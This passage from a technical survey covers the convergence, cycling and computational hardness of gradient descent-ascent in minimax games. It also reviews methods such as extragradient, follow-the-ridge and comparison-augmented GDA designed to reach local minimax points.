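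These mismatches disappear as γ grows without bound. Jin and colleagues prove that every strict local minimax point is stable for all sufficiently large γ. Conversely, a point that is stable for arbitrarily large γ must be a strict local minimax point unless f_yy has a zero eigenvalue there, in which case they call the point degenerate.

The proof follows the eigenvalues of J as γ grows. They split into a fast group and a slow group:

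- The fast eigenvalues, one for each entry of y, approach the eigenvalues of f_yy.
- The slow eigenvalues, one for each entry of x, approach −1/γ times the eigenvalues of the Schur complement S.

All the eigenvalues have negative real parts when f_yy < 0 and S > 0, which are the conditions for a strict local minimax point. For −x² + 5xy − y², where f_yy = −2 and S = 10.5, the formulas give eigenvalues near −2 and −0.105 at γ = 100. The exact values are about −1.87 and −0.11.

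y soon reaches its best local reply and then tracks it as x changes, so x in effect descends the payoff after y's best reply, a function whose curvature is S. If f curves upwards in some direction of y, y moves away from the critical point before x can change enough to bring it back, so spurious points like the origin of 1.5x² + 3xy + 0.5y² lose their stability.

How large γ must be depends on the function and the point, so no fixed value works for every game. Jin and colleagues therefore suggest thinking of the limit as GDA with a γ that rises very slowly during training.

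### How large the ratio must be

In *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria*, Fiez and Ratliff (2020) considered stationary points where neither f_yy nor S has a zero eigenvalue. They proved that such a point is stable for all γ above some finite threshold if and only if it is a strict local minimax point. They also proved that any stable point that is not a strict local minimax point becomes unstable beyond some finite γ.

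Fiez and Ratliff also show how to calculate the threshold. As γ changes, a stable point can lose its stability only when a pair of complex eigenvalues of J reaches the imaginary axis, where their sum is zero. They build a larger matrix whose eigenvalues are the sums of pairs of eigenvalues of J. The determinant of this matrix is a polynomial in γ, and it is zero exactly when some pair sums to zero. The polynomial's largest positive root is the threshold. If it has no positive root, a strict local minimax point is stable at every γ. When x and y are single numbers and f_xx and f_yy are both negative, the threshold is f_xx/f_yy, which is 1 for −x² + 5xy − y² and 200 for −x² + 0.2xy − 0.005y².

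One example game has two strict local Nash points and a third stationary point that is neither a local Nash nor a local minimax point. At γ = 1 all three are stable, so GDA can converge to the third point even though the game has local Nash points. Once γ exceeds 2, the third point is unstable and the two Nash points remain stable.

If a game has finitely many strict local minimax points, a γ above the largest of their thresholds makes all of them stable. Such a γ is hard to find for a neural network because the calculation needs the second derivatives at the solution, which are unknown before training. The calculation also requires solving an eigenvalue problem for a matrix with one row for every pair of an entry of x and an entry of y. If each network had a million weights, the matrix would have a trillion rows.

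*On Convergence of Gradient Descent Ascent* (Li, Farnia and colleagues, 2022) gives a more practical bound, one that holds for many games at once, in terms of the condition number κ = L/μ. L bounds the size of f_xx, f_xy and f_yy at the solution, and μ is the smallest downward curvature of f in y. A large κ means that the payoff f is nearly flat in some direction of y compared with its steepest curvature or the strongest interaction between x and y.

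They prove that any γ above κ makes a strict local minimax point stable for small enough steps, and that no smaller bound in terms of κ works for every function. Their counterexample is

f(x, y) = −(L/2)x² + Lxy − (μ/2)y²

where the trace is −μ + L/γ. It is negative only when γ is greater than L/μ, which is κ. With L = 100 and μ = 1, the max-player's step must be more than 100 times the min-player's.

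An individual game may be stable at a much smaller γ than the bound requires. For −x² + 5xy − y², L is 5 and μ is 2, so the bound guarantees stability for γ above 2.5, but any γ above 1 is enough.

A needlessly large γ slows convergence. In Li and colleagues' analysis, the number of steps needed to reach a given accuracy grows in proportion to γ once γ is at least 2κ. An earlier guarantee, for payoffs that are strongly concave in y everywhere, used a γ proportional to κ². For κ = 100, that means a γ of around 10,000 instead of 200, and a bound on the number of steps 50 times as large. However, the earlier guarantee holds from any starting point, while Li and colleagues' guarantee holds only near the solution.

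People who train GANs often use similar step sizes for both players, which seems to conflict with these thresholds. Li and colleagues themselves trained GANs on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with equal step sizes of 0.001 and report good results. There are at least two possible explanations, and we can't tell from sample images which is right. The GANs may have ended near points that behave like strict local Nash points, which are stable at every γ, or they may have produced good images without settling at a local solution.

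### Points where the payoff is flat in y

The theorems of Jin and colleagues and of Fiez and Ratliff do not cover degenerate points, where a stable point need not be local minimax and a local minimax point need not be stable.

Zhang and colleagues show that GDA can fail at a degenerate local minimax point for every γ. Their example is −x² + xy, where the origin is both a local and a global minimax point. Since f_yy = 0, the trace is 2/γ, which is always positive, so GDA moves away from the origin whatever the step sizes. They also prove that adding momentum or updating the players in turn does not help. Optimistic GDA and the extragradient method can converge to the origin, but only with unequal step sizes and a step for y that is not arbitrarily small. An analysis that treats training as continuous motion would therefore miss the settings that work.

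The opposite failure occurs in x² + xy + y⁴. At the origin f_yy is again zero, the trace is −2/γ and the determinant is 1/γ, so the origin is stable at every timescale ratio γ. But when x = 0 the payoff is y⁴, so the origin is a minimum for the max-player. GDA therefore converges to a point that is not local minimax.

Fiez and Ratliff point out that every local solution is strict in almost all smooth games, so degenerate solutions are rare. But neural networks are not typical smooth functions. In many discriminators, the payoff is flat along some direction of the weights, so f_yy has a zero eigenvalue at a stationary point, which makes the point degenerate.

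J also has a zero eigenvalue there, at every γ, because moving along the flat direction changes neither player's gradient. The discriminator's weights then have a curve of equivalent stationary points, and no single point on it attracts all nearby starting points. GDA may still converge to some point on the curve, and which one makes no difference to the generator. But the eigenvalue test cannot determine whether GDA converges, and the theorems on strict solutions do not apply without further work.

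### Beyond the neighbourhood of a point

An eigenvalue test also doesn't show how close to a point GDA must start to converge to it. Take x² − x⁴/(2r²) − y², with r > 0. At the origin, both eigenvalues of J are −2 at γ = 1, whatever r is. With small steps, GDA converges to the origin if x starts between −r and r, and diverges if x starts outside that range. The test gives the same result for r = 1,000 and r = 0.001, but GDA from a random start would almost never reach the origin when r = 0.001.

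Daskalakis and Panageas measured how often GDA reached a solution in one game with five variables for each player. They built a random polynomial with a strict local Nash point at the origin and drew 10,000 starting points with every variable between −5 and 5. GDA converged to the origin from 79.3% of them and optimistic GDA from 87%. The theorems guarantee only that both methods converge to the origin from some region around it, so they don't determine either percentage or what happens from the other starting points.

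Noise in the gradients is less of an obstacle. GANs and classifiers train on small random batches of images, so each step follows only an estimate of the gradient. Fiez and Ratliff extend their local convergence results to noisy gradients, as do Li and colleagues, but these results still require a run to start near a solution or come near one by itself.

Daskalakis and Panageas note that some local solutions may be poor, which matters for GANs. Stability does not show whether a solution is good. For example, a generator that produces only a few kinds of image could in principle be at a stable point, if no small change to its weights helps against a discriminator that adjusts slightly.

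The theorems also do not guarantee that GDA converges. The result on unstable points limits where a convergent run can end, but it does not rule out a run that cycles forever.

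## Theorems on cycling and computational hardness

In some games GDA cycles from almost every starting point. In the simplest example of cycling, each player chooses a single number. There are also games in which no algorithm can quickly find even a stationary point.

### The game xy

On f(x, y) = xy, GDA with the same step size η for both players spirals away from the only solution, the origin, because each step multiplies the distance from the origin by √(1 + η²). For η = 0.1, the distance grows about 1.64-fold in 100 steps. Each step follows a tangent to a circle around the origin, so it ends outside that circle. Smaller steps stay closer to the circle. With η = 0.01, 1,000 steps take the players about as far around the origin but increase the distance by only 5%. In continuous time, the players would circle the origin at a constant distance.

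People who train GANs usually update the players in turn, as *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) points out. If y's update uses the new x, x² + y² − ηxy stays constant, so for η below 2 the iterates stay on an ellipse. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) proves that the alternating iterates stay bounded but do not converge, while their running average approaches the origin.

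Like optimistic GDA, the extragradient method converges on the game xy. It takes a trial step, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to step from the original point. But xy is an unusual game, because a very small change to it can alter where these methods end up.

### Cycles that attract nearby starts

Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020), in *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms*, added a small term to the game:

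f(x, y) = xy + c(½y² − ¼y⁴), with c small and positive

In continuous motion, ½(x² + y²) now changes at the rate c(y² − y⁴). Averaged over a circle of radius r, y² is r²/2 and y⁴ is 3r⁴/8, so the radius grows when r² is below 4/3 and shrinks when r² is above it. From every start except the origin, the players approach an attracting limit cycle with a radius of about 1.15. The only stationary point is the origin, which is not on the cycle and repels nearby starts.

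For c = 1 this is the mirror image of the example from Zhang and colleagues that has global minimax points but no local ones. The global minimax points are (0, 1) and (0, −1) for every positive c, because any move from x = 0 raises one of the max-player's two peaks, as in 0.2xy − cos y. But GDA uses the gradient only at the current y. While y is near 1, the min-player keeps lowering x until the peak near 1 disappears, and then y moves to the peak near −1 and x starts to rise.

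A larger timescale ratio γ does not stop the cycle. Eliminating x from the two equations of motion gives

y″ − c(1 − 3y²)y′ + y/γ = 0

which is a rescaled form of the van der Pol oscillator, a standard model of self-sustained oscillation in electrical circuits. It has an attracting cycle for every positive c and γ. The theorems on large γ guarantee that strict local minimax points become stable, but this game has none.

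The extragradient method also ends up on the cycle if its steps are small enough. Near the origin, its correction shrinks the distance to the origin by a fraction of about η²/2 per step, while the added term increases it by about cη/2, so the distance grows when η is below about c. Hsieh and colleagues prove a general version of this result for step sizes that shrink over time. GDA, alternating GDA, optimistic GDA and extragradient all end up following the same continuous motion, even with noisy gradients. Each method therefore converges to an attractor of that motion with high probability if it starts nearby with small enough steps. In simulations, Adam, an adaptive method common in GAN training, also failed on their examples.

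Their second example is

f(x, y) = x(y − 0.45) + φ(x) − φ(y), where φ(z) = z²/4 − z⁴/2 + z⁶/6

It has a stable point near (0.08, 0.41), but an unstable cycle around that point repels runs that approach from outside, and they end on a second, larger cycle. Hsieh and colleagues describe the stable point as a desirable solution that the methods are unlikely to find. By the definitions used here, it is a local maximin point but not a solution of the game in which x moves first, because f_yy is about +0.37 there, so the max-player is at a local minimum. The point loses its stability once γ exceeds about 1.24. The example still shows that a point can pass the eigenvalue test even though runs from most starting points don't reach it.

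Averaging is not a general remedy either, because on these games the running average of the iterates can settle at a point that is not stationary.

### Letcher's impossibility result

In gradient descent on a single loss, every small enough step lowers the loss unless the gradient is zero, so the method can never return to an earlier point. *On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization* (Letcher, 2020) proves that no method can have a similar guarantee for games.

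Letcher calls an algorithm reasonable if it meets two conditions. It may come to rest only at stationary points, and it must almost never converge to a strict maximum, a stationary point where each player's own loss curves downwards and any small move would help. Letcher then constructed a two-player game whose only stationary point is a strict maximum. Both players' losses grow without bound far from the origin. An algorithm has four possible outcomes in this game:

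- it diverges, and both players' losses become infinite;
- it converges to the strict maximum;
- it stops at a point that is not stationary;
- it stays bounded but never converges.

A reasonable algorithm can only diverge or cycle. In 1,000 runs of each of several published methods, with a step size of 0.01, every run cycled.

This game is not strictly zero-sum, because each player also has a loss term of its own. In a zero-sum game, the two losses could not both become infinite, since one player's loss is the other's gain. For the zero-sum case Letcher gives a separate example:

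f(x, y) = xy − x²/2 + y²/2 + x⁴/4 − y⁴/4

In continuous motion, ½(x² + y²) changes at the rate x² + y² − x⁴ − y⁴. This rate is positive within distance 1 of the origin, except at the origin itself, and negative beyond distance √2. The players therefore end up in the ring between these distances, which contains no stationary point, and circle there forever. Letcher proves that GDA, alternating GDA, extragradient, optimistic GDA and several other methods almost surely stay bounded without converging when their steps are small enough.

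It follows that a reasonable algorithm that stays bounded has no measure of progress in either game. If some quantity fell at every step, the algorithm would have to approach a resting point, and the only candidate is the strict maximum.

An algorithm can fail to converge even when a good solution exists. Letcher altered the first game in a tiny region around the origin so that its only stationary point became a strict local solution for both players. A run that starts outside the region behaves as before. For any fixed distribution of starting points, the region can be made small enough that a reasonable algorithm fails with probability arbitrarily close to one.

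### The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition

These examples might suggest that GDA fails only when the payoff is badly shaped. In ordinary minimisation, one well-known condition on the shape of a function guarantees convergence without requiring convexity. A function g satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition if, for some constant K and every z,

g(z) − inf g ≤ K |∇g(z)|²

where inf g is the lowest value that g approaches. The gradient can then be small only where g is close to its lowest value, so every stationary point is a global minimum. For example, x² + 3 sin² x satisfies the condition on any bounded interval around zero, although it curves downwards in places. Under this condition, gradient descent with small enough steps converges to a minimum at a geometric rate.

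A payoff f satisfies the two-sided version if f meets the condition in x for every fixed y, and −f meets it in y for every fixed x, with the same K throughout. Any stationary point is then a Nash equilibrium. Earlier work had shown that GDA converges under this two-sided condition if the players' timescales differ enough, but not whether it also converges when they are equal.

Mourrat (2026) proved in *PL Conditions Do Not Guarantee Convergence of Gradient Descent-Ascent Dynamics* that the players can cycle forever even when f satisfies the two-sided PL condition. Mourrat constructed a smooth function on a square that satisfies this condition and has a single stationary point, at the origin. Near the origin, the function is about 0.127x² + xy − 0.127y² and the eigenvalues of J are about −0.25 ± i, so nearby runs spiral inwards. Further out, the function has a different shape, under which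 the motion conserves a quantity and the players follow closed loops around the solution without converging to it. A whole region of starting points leads to such loops. Cycling can also occur when f is strongly convex in x and satisfies the PL condition in y.

In the first game of Hsieh and colleagues and in Letcher's zero-sum game, the players circle a point that is undesirable for both. Mourrat's game has a unique Nash equilibrium that is stable, yet GDA can circle it forever. The proof covers only the case where both players move continuously and at equal speeds. Mourrat expects the same result for GDA with finite steps but leaves the proof to future work.

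### How long it takes to find a stationary point

A better method might replace one that cycles, so the next question is how fast any algorithm could be. Researchers usually study this on a box, where every coordinate of x and y lies between 0 and 1. From here on, ε is the required accuracy, not an attacker's budget. A point is ε-approximately stationary if no allowed move by either player improves that player's payoff by more than ε, to first order.

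Such a point always exists. A GDA step followed by a projection back into the box is a continuous map from the box to itself, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some point maps to itself. But the theorem gives no efficient way to find it.

With a single minimising player, an approximate stationary point is easy to find. Suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1 and its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved. Inside the box, a gradient descent step with step size 1/L lowers the loss by at least ε²/(2L) wherever the gradient is longer than ε. Since the loss can fall by at most 1 in total, there can be at most 2L/ε² such steps. For L = 1 and ε = 0.01, that is 20,000 steps, regardless of the number of variables. When a step would leave the box, projected gradient descent gives a bound of the same order, 1/ε².

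The argument fails for two players because improving moves can form a loop. Suppose the payoff is (x − y)² on the unit square and play starts from (0, 0), where the payoff is 0. The max-player moves y to 1, which raises the payoff to 1, and the min-player moves x to 1, which brings it back to 0. The max-player then returns y to 0 and the min-player returns x to 0. Each move helped the player who made it, yet both are back where they started. If both players were minimising the same function, every move would lower it, so they could never return to an earlier point. Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020), in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, identify this difference as the basic reason games are harder. In minimisation, the function's value indicates how far along a path a point lies, whereas in a game the same few values can recur along a very long path.

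### PPAD and coupled constraints

Computer scientists describe the difficulty of such problems with the class PPAD. Its defining problem involves a huge but finite network of one-way links. Every node has at most one link in and one link out, so the network consists of separate lines and loops. A short program gives the neighbours of any node. Given the start of one line, the task is to find the end of that line, or either end of another. The line must end somewhere because the network is finite. But if nodes have 100-bit names, there are about 10³⁰ of them, and following the line could take nearly that many steps.

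PPAD contains every problem that can be translated efficiently into this one. A problem is PPAD-hard if an efficient algorithm for it could be used to solve every problem in PPAD efficiently, and PPAD-complete if it also belongs to the class. Finding a Nash equilibrium of an ordinary two-player game that need not be zero-sum is PPAD-complete. Researchers generally believe that PPAD-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, whose running time would grow no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

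Daskalakis and colleagues proved that finding an approximate stationary point is PPAD-complete when the players' constraints are coupled, so that the allowed values of x depend on y. They also proved that, in this setting, any algorithm that uses only the values and gradients of f can need exponentially many evaluations.

Coupling did much of the work in their proof. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) shows that with coupled constraints the problem is hard even for bilinear payoffs, which are easy when each player has its own constraints. The construction can be summarised in one formula. Let F be a vector field on the box, and let

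f(x, y) = F(x) · (x − y)

If x and y are nearly equal, both players' gradient steps point along −F(x). A stationary point is then one that a step along −F would leave unchanged, perhaps because the boundary of the box blocks the step. Finding such a point is PPAD-hard for suitable F. The argument depends on the coupled constraint, which keeps x close to y. But no such constraint links a generator's weights to a discriminator's, or a classifier's weights to an attacker's perturbation.

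### Hardness with independent constraints

In February 2026, Bernasconi and Castiglioni proved in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* that the problem is still PPAD-hard when each player's variables are constrained to a separate box. In a zero-sum game, the proof can't simply make one player imitate the other, as hardness proofs for other games do, because whatever the imitator gains by staying close, the other player loses, so the other player moves away.

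Their solution uses two PPAD-hard problems at once. The first is the resting-place problem above, with a force that depends linearly on position. The second is a network of logic gates, possibly with loops, in which the task is to give every node a value of 0, 1 or "undetermined" that satisfies all the gates. They combine the two in a single payoff:

1. Each node of the network gets a block of x-variables and a block of y-variables. The node has the value 1 if the two blocks are far apart and 0 if they are close together.
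2. The payoff calculates what each gate should output from the distances at its inputs. If the output should be 0, both players' gradients bring the blocks at the output node together.
3. If the output should be 1, the payoff switches on a copy of the resting-place problem at that node. The blocks can then stay close only at a solution of that problem. Otherwise they end up far apart, and the node correctly has the value 1.

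Every approximate stationary point therefore contains either a resting place or a correct assignment for the network, and both are PPAD-hard to find.

The variables at a node also affect the gates it feeds into, which adds an unwanted term with coefficient Δ to their gradients. Bernasconi and Castiglioni make n copies of the variables and give copy i an extra payoff of M_i times its squared distance, where the M_i are evenly spaced guesses for −Δ. If M_i + Δ is large, the players keep that copy's distance to the order of 1/|M_i + Δ|. The sum of these distances over all copies grows only like log n, and so does Δ. The range of guesses grows like n, so with enough copies some guesses nearly cancel Δ, and the argument works on those copies.

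The result holds even when ε shrinks only as a power of 1/d, where d is the number of variables for each player. Unless PPAD-hard problems have efficient algorithms, no method can find approximate stationary points of every smooth game in time polynomial in d and 1/ε.

In May 2026, Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues removed that condition in *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries*. Their theorem covers algorithms that, like GDA and its variants, can access f only by querying its value and gradient at chosen points. In the worst case, any such algorithm needs a number of queries exponential in d, even with unlimited computation between queries. The February proof could not show this, because an algorithm given the whole gate network could solve it by computation alone. The new proof adds a gate whose output table is hidden, so an algorithm can obtain an entry only by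 querying it.

### Simpler payoffs and fewer variables

The problem remains hard for simpler payoffs than those in these two proofs. In June 2026, *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues) and *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues) independently proved PPAD-hardness for quadratic payoffs on a box. This holds even when no variable is squared, so f is linear in each variable when the others are fixed.

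The box makes a difference because the gradient of a quadratic function is linear, so on the whole space, solving a set of linear equations gives a stationary point if there is one. On a box, an algorithm also has to work out which combination of variables ends up at the limits.

The problem is much easier if the payoff is concave in y. Wu, Gu and Yang (2026), in *Lower Bounds for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization*, proved that a broad class of deterministic gradient methods then needs on the order of 1/ε³ queries, and known methods match this up to a logarithmic factor. They measure stationarity by the payoff after the max-player's best reply, so this bound is not directly comparable with 1/ε² for minimisation. But both are polynomial, and the number of queries becomes exponential only when the payoff is also non-concave in y.

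In October 2026, Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues proved in *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* that the problem is CLS-hard when each player has one variable. CLS is the smaller class of PPAD problems that can also be solved by local search, in which every move improves some score and the search must therefore end. A standard example is finding a stationary point of a single function to very high accuracy. CLS-hardness is weaker evidence of difficulty than PPAD-hardness, but no polynomial-time algorithm is known for CLS-hard problems either.

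In this result, "polynomial" has the stricter meaning of polynomial in log(1/ε), the number of digits of accuracy. Under the usual assumption, no algorithm for the problem runs in that time. For a single function of one variable, bisection does, because each query gains one binary digit. For games, Kalavasis and colleagues also prove that any deterministic algorithm needs at least on the order of 1/√ε queries. At ε = 10⁻⁶ that is about 1,000, up to a constant factor, while bisection would need about 20. With only two variables, a search over a fine grid still succeeds in a number of queries polynomial in 1/ε, so the exponential number of queries arises only with many variables.

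### Why stronger solutions are no easier to find

All these theorems concern stationary points, the weakest kind of solution. In (x − y)², every point with x = y is stationary, although the max-player would gain by any move. Local Nash points and local minimax points are stationary points that meet further conditions, so the lower bounds would also apply to any algorithm that always found one of them.

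Even with this reasoning, the theorems do not show that finding a local minimax point is hard in games known to have one. Some games have no local Nash or local minimax point, and the hard games in the proofs may be among them. The reasoning also does not cover global minimax points, which need not be stationary, but finding those is already NP-hard in general.

### What the theorems leave open for real networks

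A worst-case theorem shows that an algorithm fails on some games, but not that it fails on typical ones. The hard payoffs contain gate networks or hidden tables, and nobody has shown that a GAN trained on photographs contains anything similar. Similarly, finding the global minimum of a single network's non-convex loss is intractable in the worst case, yet gradient descent trains large networks well.

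The proofs by Letcher and by Hsieh and colleagues also leave open whether cycles occur in large GANs, although *Limiting Behaviors of Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization via Continuous-Time Systems* (Grimmer, Lu and colleagues, 2020) reports cycling in a very small one. A GAN does not have to reach a stationary point to be useful, since its users can stop training whenever the images look good enough.

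The theorems imply that no gradient method is guaranteed to reach a stationary point of every smooth game in a reasonable time. A claim that minimax training "ends at" a particular kind of point therefore needs evidence about the game in question. Lindqvist and Izmailov's argument for the Minimax Defense assumes that training ends at such a point.

The difficulty of the game does not carry over to an attacker either. Once training is over, the classifier's weights are fixed, and the attacker only has to increase the loss as a function of the perturbation. No second player moves in response, so the loops described above cannot arise. If the loss is smooth, projected gradient steps reach an approximately stationary perturbation in order 1/ε² steps. This perturbation may not be the most damaging one within the budget, but the attacker only needs one that changes the label.

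## Methods designed to reach local minimax points

GDA can fail to reach a local minimax point in two ways. The players may circle the point without getting closer, or the min-player's step may move them away from it, because f can curve downwards in x there. Extragradient and optimistic GDA mainly fix the circling. Later methods also counter the movement away from the point, using second derivatives, unequal step sizes or direct comparisons of the payoff.

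### Extragradient and optimistic GDA

Write z for the pair (x, y) and F(z) for the direction of a GDA step, (−∇_x f, ∇_y f). An extragradient step, with z′ as its trial point, is then

z′ = z + ηF(z)

z ← z + ηF(z′)

For f = xy, F(x, y) = (−y, x), and one step takes (x, y) to ((1 − η²)x − ηy, (1 − η²)y + ηx). This multiplies the distance from the origin by √(1 − η² + η⁴). At η = 0.1 the factor is about 0.995, so 100 steps shrink the distance to about 61% of its starting value, whereas GDA increases it.

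Optimistic GDA computes one new gradient per step, where extragradient computes two. It reuses the previous gradient and moves along 2F(z_t) − F(z_{t−1}). When F is linear, this equals F(2z_t − z_{t−1}), the direction at the point the players would reach by repeating their last move. *On the Suboptimality of Negative Momentum for Minimax Optimization* (2020) uses this extrapolated form to write GDA, optimistic GDA and momentum methods as one update with different constants. On xy with η = 0.1, optimistic GDA also shrinks the distance to about 0.61 in 100 steps, with half as many gradient evaluations as extragradient.

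Both methods converge when f is convex in x and concave in y, if the steps are small enough. But Hsieh, Iutzeler and colleagues (2020), in *Explore aggressively, update conservatively*, showed that extragradient with noisy gradients may fail to converge even on games like xy. They proposed making the trial step longer than the final one.

Neither method accounts for which player moves first. At γ = 1, the origin of −3x² + 4xy − y² is a strict local minimax point, but both eigenvalues of J there are +2. Extragradient then multiplies displacements by about 1 + 2η + 4η² per step, so it diverges even faster than GDA.

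### Follow-the-ridge

For each x near a strict local minimax point, y has a local best reply, and these replies form a ridge in the payoff. On the ridge ∇_y f is zero, so a GDA step changes only x and leaves the ridge. Wang, Zhang and Ba (2019), in *On Solving Minimax Optimization Locally*, added a term that moves y along with its best reply:

x ← x − (η/γ) ∇_x f

y ← y + η ∇_y f + (η/γ) f_yy⁻¹ f_yx ∇_x f

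For a given x, the function −3x² + 4xy − y² is largest at y = 2x, so this line is the ridge. At the point (1, 2) on the ridge, the gradient in x is 2, so with η = 0.1 and γ = 1, the first step reduces x to 0.8. GDA would leave y at 2, but the extra term is 0.1 · (−½) · 4 · 2 = −0.4, which moves y to 1.6, the maximiser for the new x. Each later step also shrinks both coordinates by a fifth.

Near a stationary point, the stability of follow-the-ridge depends on the eigenvalues of f_yy and of −S/γ, where S is the Schur complement. This holds for every γ, whereas the eigenvalues of GDA approach these values only as γ grows without bound. Wang and colleagues conclude that, with suitable step sizes, every strictly stable point of their method is local minimax and every local minimax point is stable. The eigenvalues are also real, so the iterates do not spiral and ordinary momentum speeds up convergence.

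The guarantee is local and requires f_yy to be invertible. Each step also requires solving a system of linear equations with as many unknowns as y has entries. Wang and colleagues used the conjugate gradient method, which solves the system approximately from products of the second-derivative matrix with vectors. Each product takes about as much computation as a few gradients, and the computer never has to store the matrix.

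### Cubic regularisation

A method can converge from any starting point if f is strongly concave in y for every x. The payoff after the max-player's best reply, Φ(x) = max over y of f(x, y), is then a smooth function whose second derivative equals S on the ridge. Finding a local minimax point amounts to finding a point where Φ has zero gradient and does not curve downwards.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *A Cubic Regularization Approach for Finding Local Minimax Points*, first take gradient steps in y to approximate the best reply. They then choose the step u in x that minimises

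g · u + ½ uᵀSu + (M/6)|u|³

where g is the estimated gradient of Φ and M is a constant. If Φ curves downwards in some direction, the quadratic term makes a move that way worthwhile even when g is zero. The cubic term keeps the step short enough for the approximation to hold.

A combination of Φ and the recent step lengths decreases at every iteration, which rules out cycles. Letcher's examples have no such decreasing quantity, but they are not concave in y. To reach accuracy ε, the method needs on the order of κ^2.5/ε^1.5 gradients and κ²/ε² matrix-vector products, up to logarithmic factors. The guarantee does not extend to GANs, because a GAN's payoff is not strongly concave in the discriminator's weights.

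### Two-timescale extragradient

Follow-the-ridge and cubic regularisation both fail where f is flat in some direction of y. *Two-timescale Extragradient for Finding Local Minimax Points* (Chae, Kim and Kim, 2023) keeps the extragradient update but divides the min-player's part of both steps by γ. When f(x, y) = xy, this method converges to the origin for any γ of at least 1 if η is small, whereas GDA moves away from the origin for every γ.

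Their analysis replaces S with a restricted Schur complement, which measures the curvature only for moves of x that leave the slope of f unchanged along every flat direction of y. If a move of x changes the slope along a flat direction, the max-player can gain by moving in that direction, so the curvature in x matters less. For xy and −x² + xy, every move of x changes this slope, so no moves remain to be checked.

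Suppose that, at a stationary point, the full matrix of second derivatives of f is invertible, f_yy or the restricted complement is also invertible, and neither of these two has an eigenvalue of the wrong sign. Then, for large γ, the method converges to the point from nearby starts if two more conditions hold. The quantity s₀, which measures how strongly the min-player pushes away, must be below 1/(2L), where L bounds the second derivatives of f. The step size η must be below 1/L but not too small.

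The condition on s₀ excludes some simple games, such as −x² + xy, where s₀ is 1 and L is about 2.41. Extragradient converges to the origin in this game only if η is above 2, but the theorem allows only steps below about 0.41. In *Double-Step Alternating Extragradient with Increasing Timescale Separation for Finding Local Minimax Points*, Kim and Kim (2024) tried to widen the range with a second alternating step and a γ that grows during training.

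### Comparison-augmented GDA

A method that reaches every point satisfying the second-order conditions may still converge to one that is not a local minimax point. For example, the origin satisfies these conditions in x² + xy + y⁴, but it is a minimum for the max-player. *Open Problem* (Chae, Kim and Kim, 2023) therefore asks whether any first-order method, one that uses only values and gradients of f, converges only to local minimax points.

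In November 2026, Hu and Simchi-Levi gave a partial answer with comparison-augmented GDA. It covers calm local minimax points, where the max-player's reply need be no more than proportional to the min-player's move, if the full matrix of second derivatives is invertible there. Such points are nondegenerate in their terminology, even if f_yy alone has a zero eigenvalue. (Jin and colleagues call a point degenerate when f_yy has one.)

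The method has three variables. Besides x and y, it keeps an auxiliary variable v, a slow-moving copy of y:

x ← x − (η/γ) ∇_x f(x, y)

ỹ = y + η (∇_y f(x, y) − s(y − v))

v ← v + (ηs/γ)(y − v)

The right-hand sides all use the old values, and η is 1/(4L). The term −s(y − v) pulls y towards v. While v is nearly constant, this has the same effect as subtracting (s/2)|y − v|² from the payoff f, which makes it curve downwards in y where it was flat. In −x² + xy, f_yy changes from 0 to −s, and the Schur complement becomes −2 + 1/s. This is positive when s is below ½, so the method converges to the origin when γ is large enough, without the long steps that extragradient needs. At a stationary point of the method, v equals y and the added term is zero, so the stationary points are still those of f.

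The comparison comes next. The method picks a random point ŷ within distance ℓ of ỹ and moves y there only if, at the new x,

f(x, ŷ) > f(x, ỹ) + ϑ, with ϑ = ℓ√(Lℓ(|∇f| + s|y − v|))

where |∇f| and |y − v| are the values before the step. Otherwise y moves to ỹ. Near the origin of x² + xy + y⁴, the margin ϑ shrinks to zero with the gradient, but a jump of fixed size still gains about ŷ⁴. Sooner or later the gain exceeds the margin, and y leaves.

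The margin also prevents needless jumps near a real solution. On xy, a jump gains at most |x|ℓ, and the margin exceeds this gain when |x| is below about Lℓ. In 30 test runs on xy, Hu and Simchi-Levi's method accepted no jumps and approached the origin. With the margin set to zero, it accepted a median of about 1,000 jumps in 2,000 iterations and never settled.

The right values of s, γ and ℓ depend on the unknown solution, so the method finds them by trial. A trial with scale q uses s = Lq, γ = 1/q² and ℓ = q. Its n-th step may be no longer than α²(1 − α)ⁿ, where α is at most ½ and depends on the gradient at the start of the trial. If a step exceeds this limit, the method starts a new trial. The first few trials restart near the current point and halve q each time. Later trials use a random q and start from random points drawn from a normal distribution around the original starting point.

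Hu and Simchi-Levi prove two theorems for payoffs with bounded, continuous second derivatives and no constraints on x or y:

- **Local convergence.** Every nondegenerate calm local minimax point attracts the method from all sufficiently close starts. After finitely many restarts, the distance to the point falls geometrically. Other stationary points may be degenerate.
- **Global convergence.** Suppose that f has a calm local minimax point and that none of its stationary points is degenerate. From any start that is not itself stationary, the method then converges to a calm local minimax point with probability one.

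The second theorem resolves the open question for games that meet its conditions, but many neural networks don't meet them. If weights can be rescaled without changing the output, the full matrix of second derivatives has a zero eigenvalue. A small penalty on the size of the weights can remove it, and Wang and colleagues added one to the discriminator to make f_yy invertible. The generator would need one too for the theorem to apply. The question remains open for degenerate points and for points that are not calm.

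Some of the points the method finds may also not be worth finding. The origin is a calm local minimax point of −x² + xy, but if y must stay between −1 and 1, the min-player can push the payoff below zero by moving x beyond 1. Chae and colleagues suggest a stricter definition, under which the max-player may reply only in directions where f curves in y. This would exclude the origin.

### Global guarantees and the exponential lower bounds

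In the worst case, any method that uses only values and gradients needs exponentially many queries to find even an approximate stationary point. Hu and Simchi-Levi's global theorem is consistent with this, because it guarantees only that the method eventually succeeds with probability one and sets no limit on the number of restarts.

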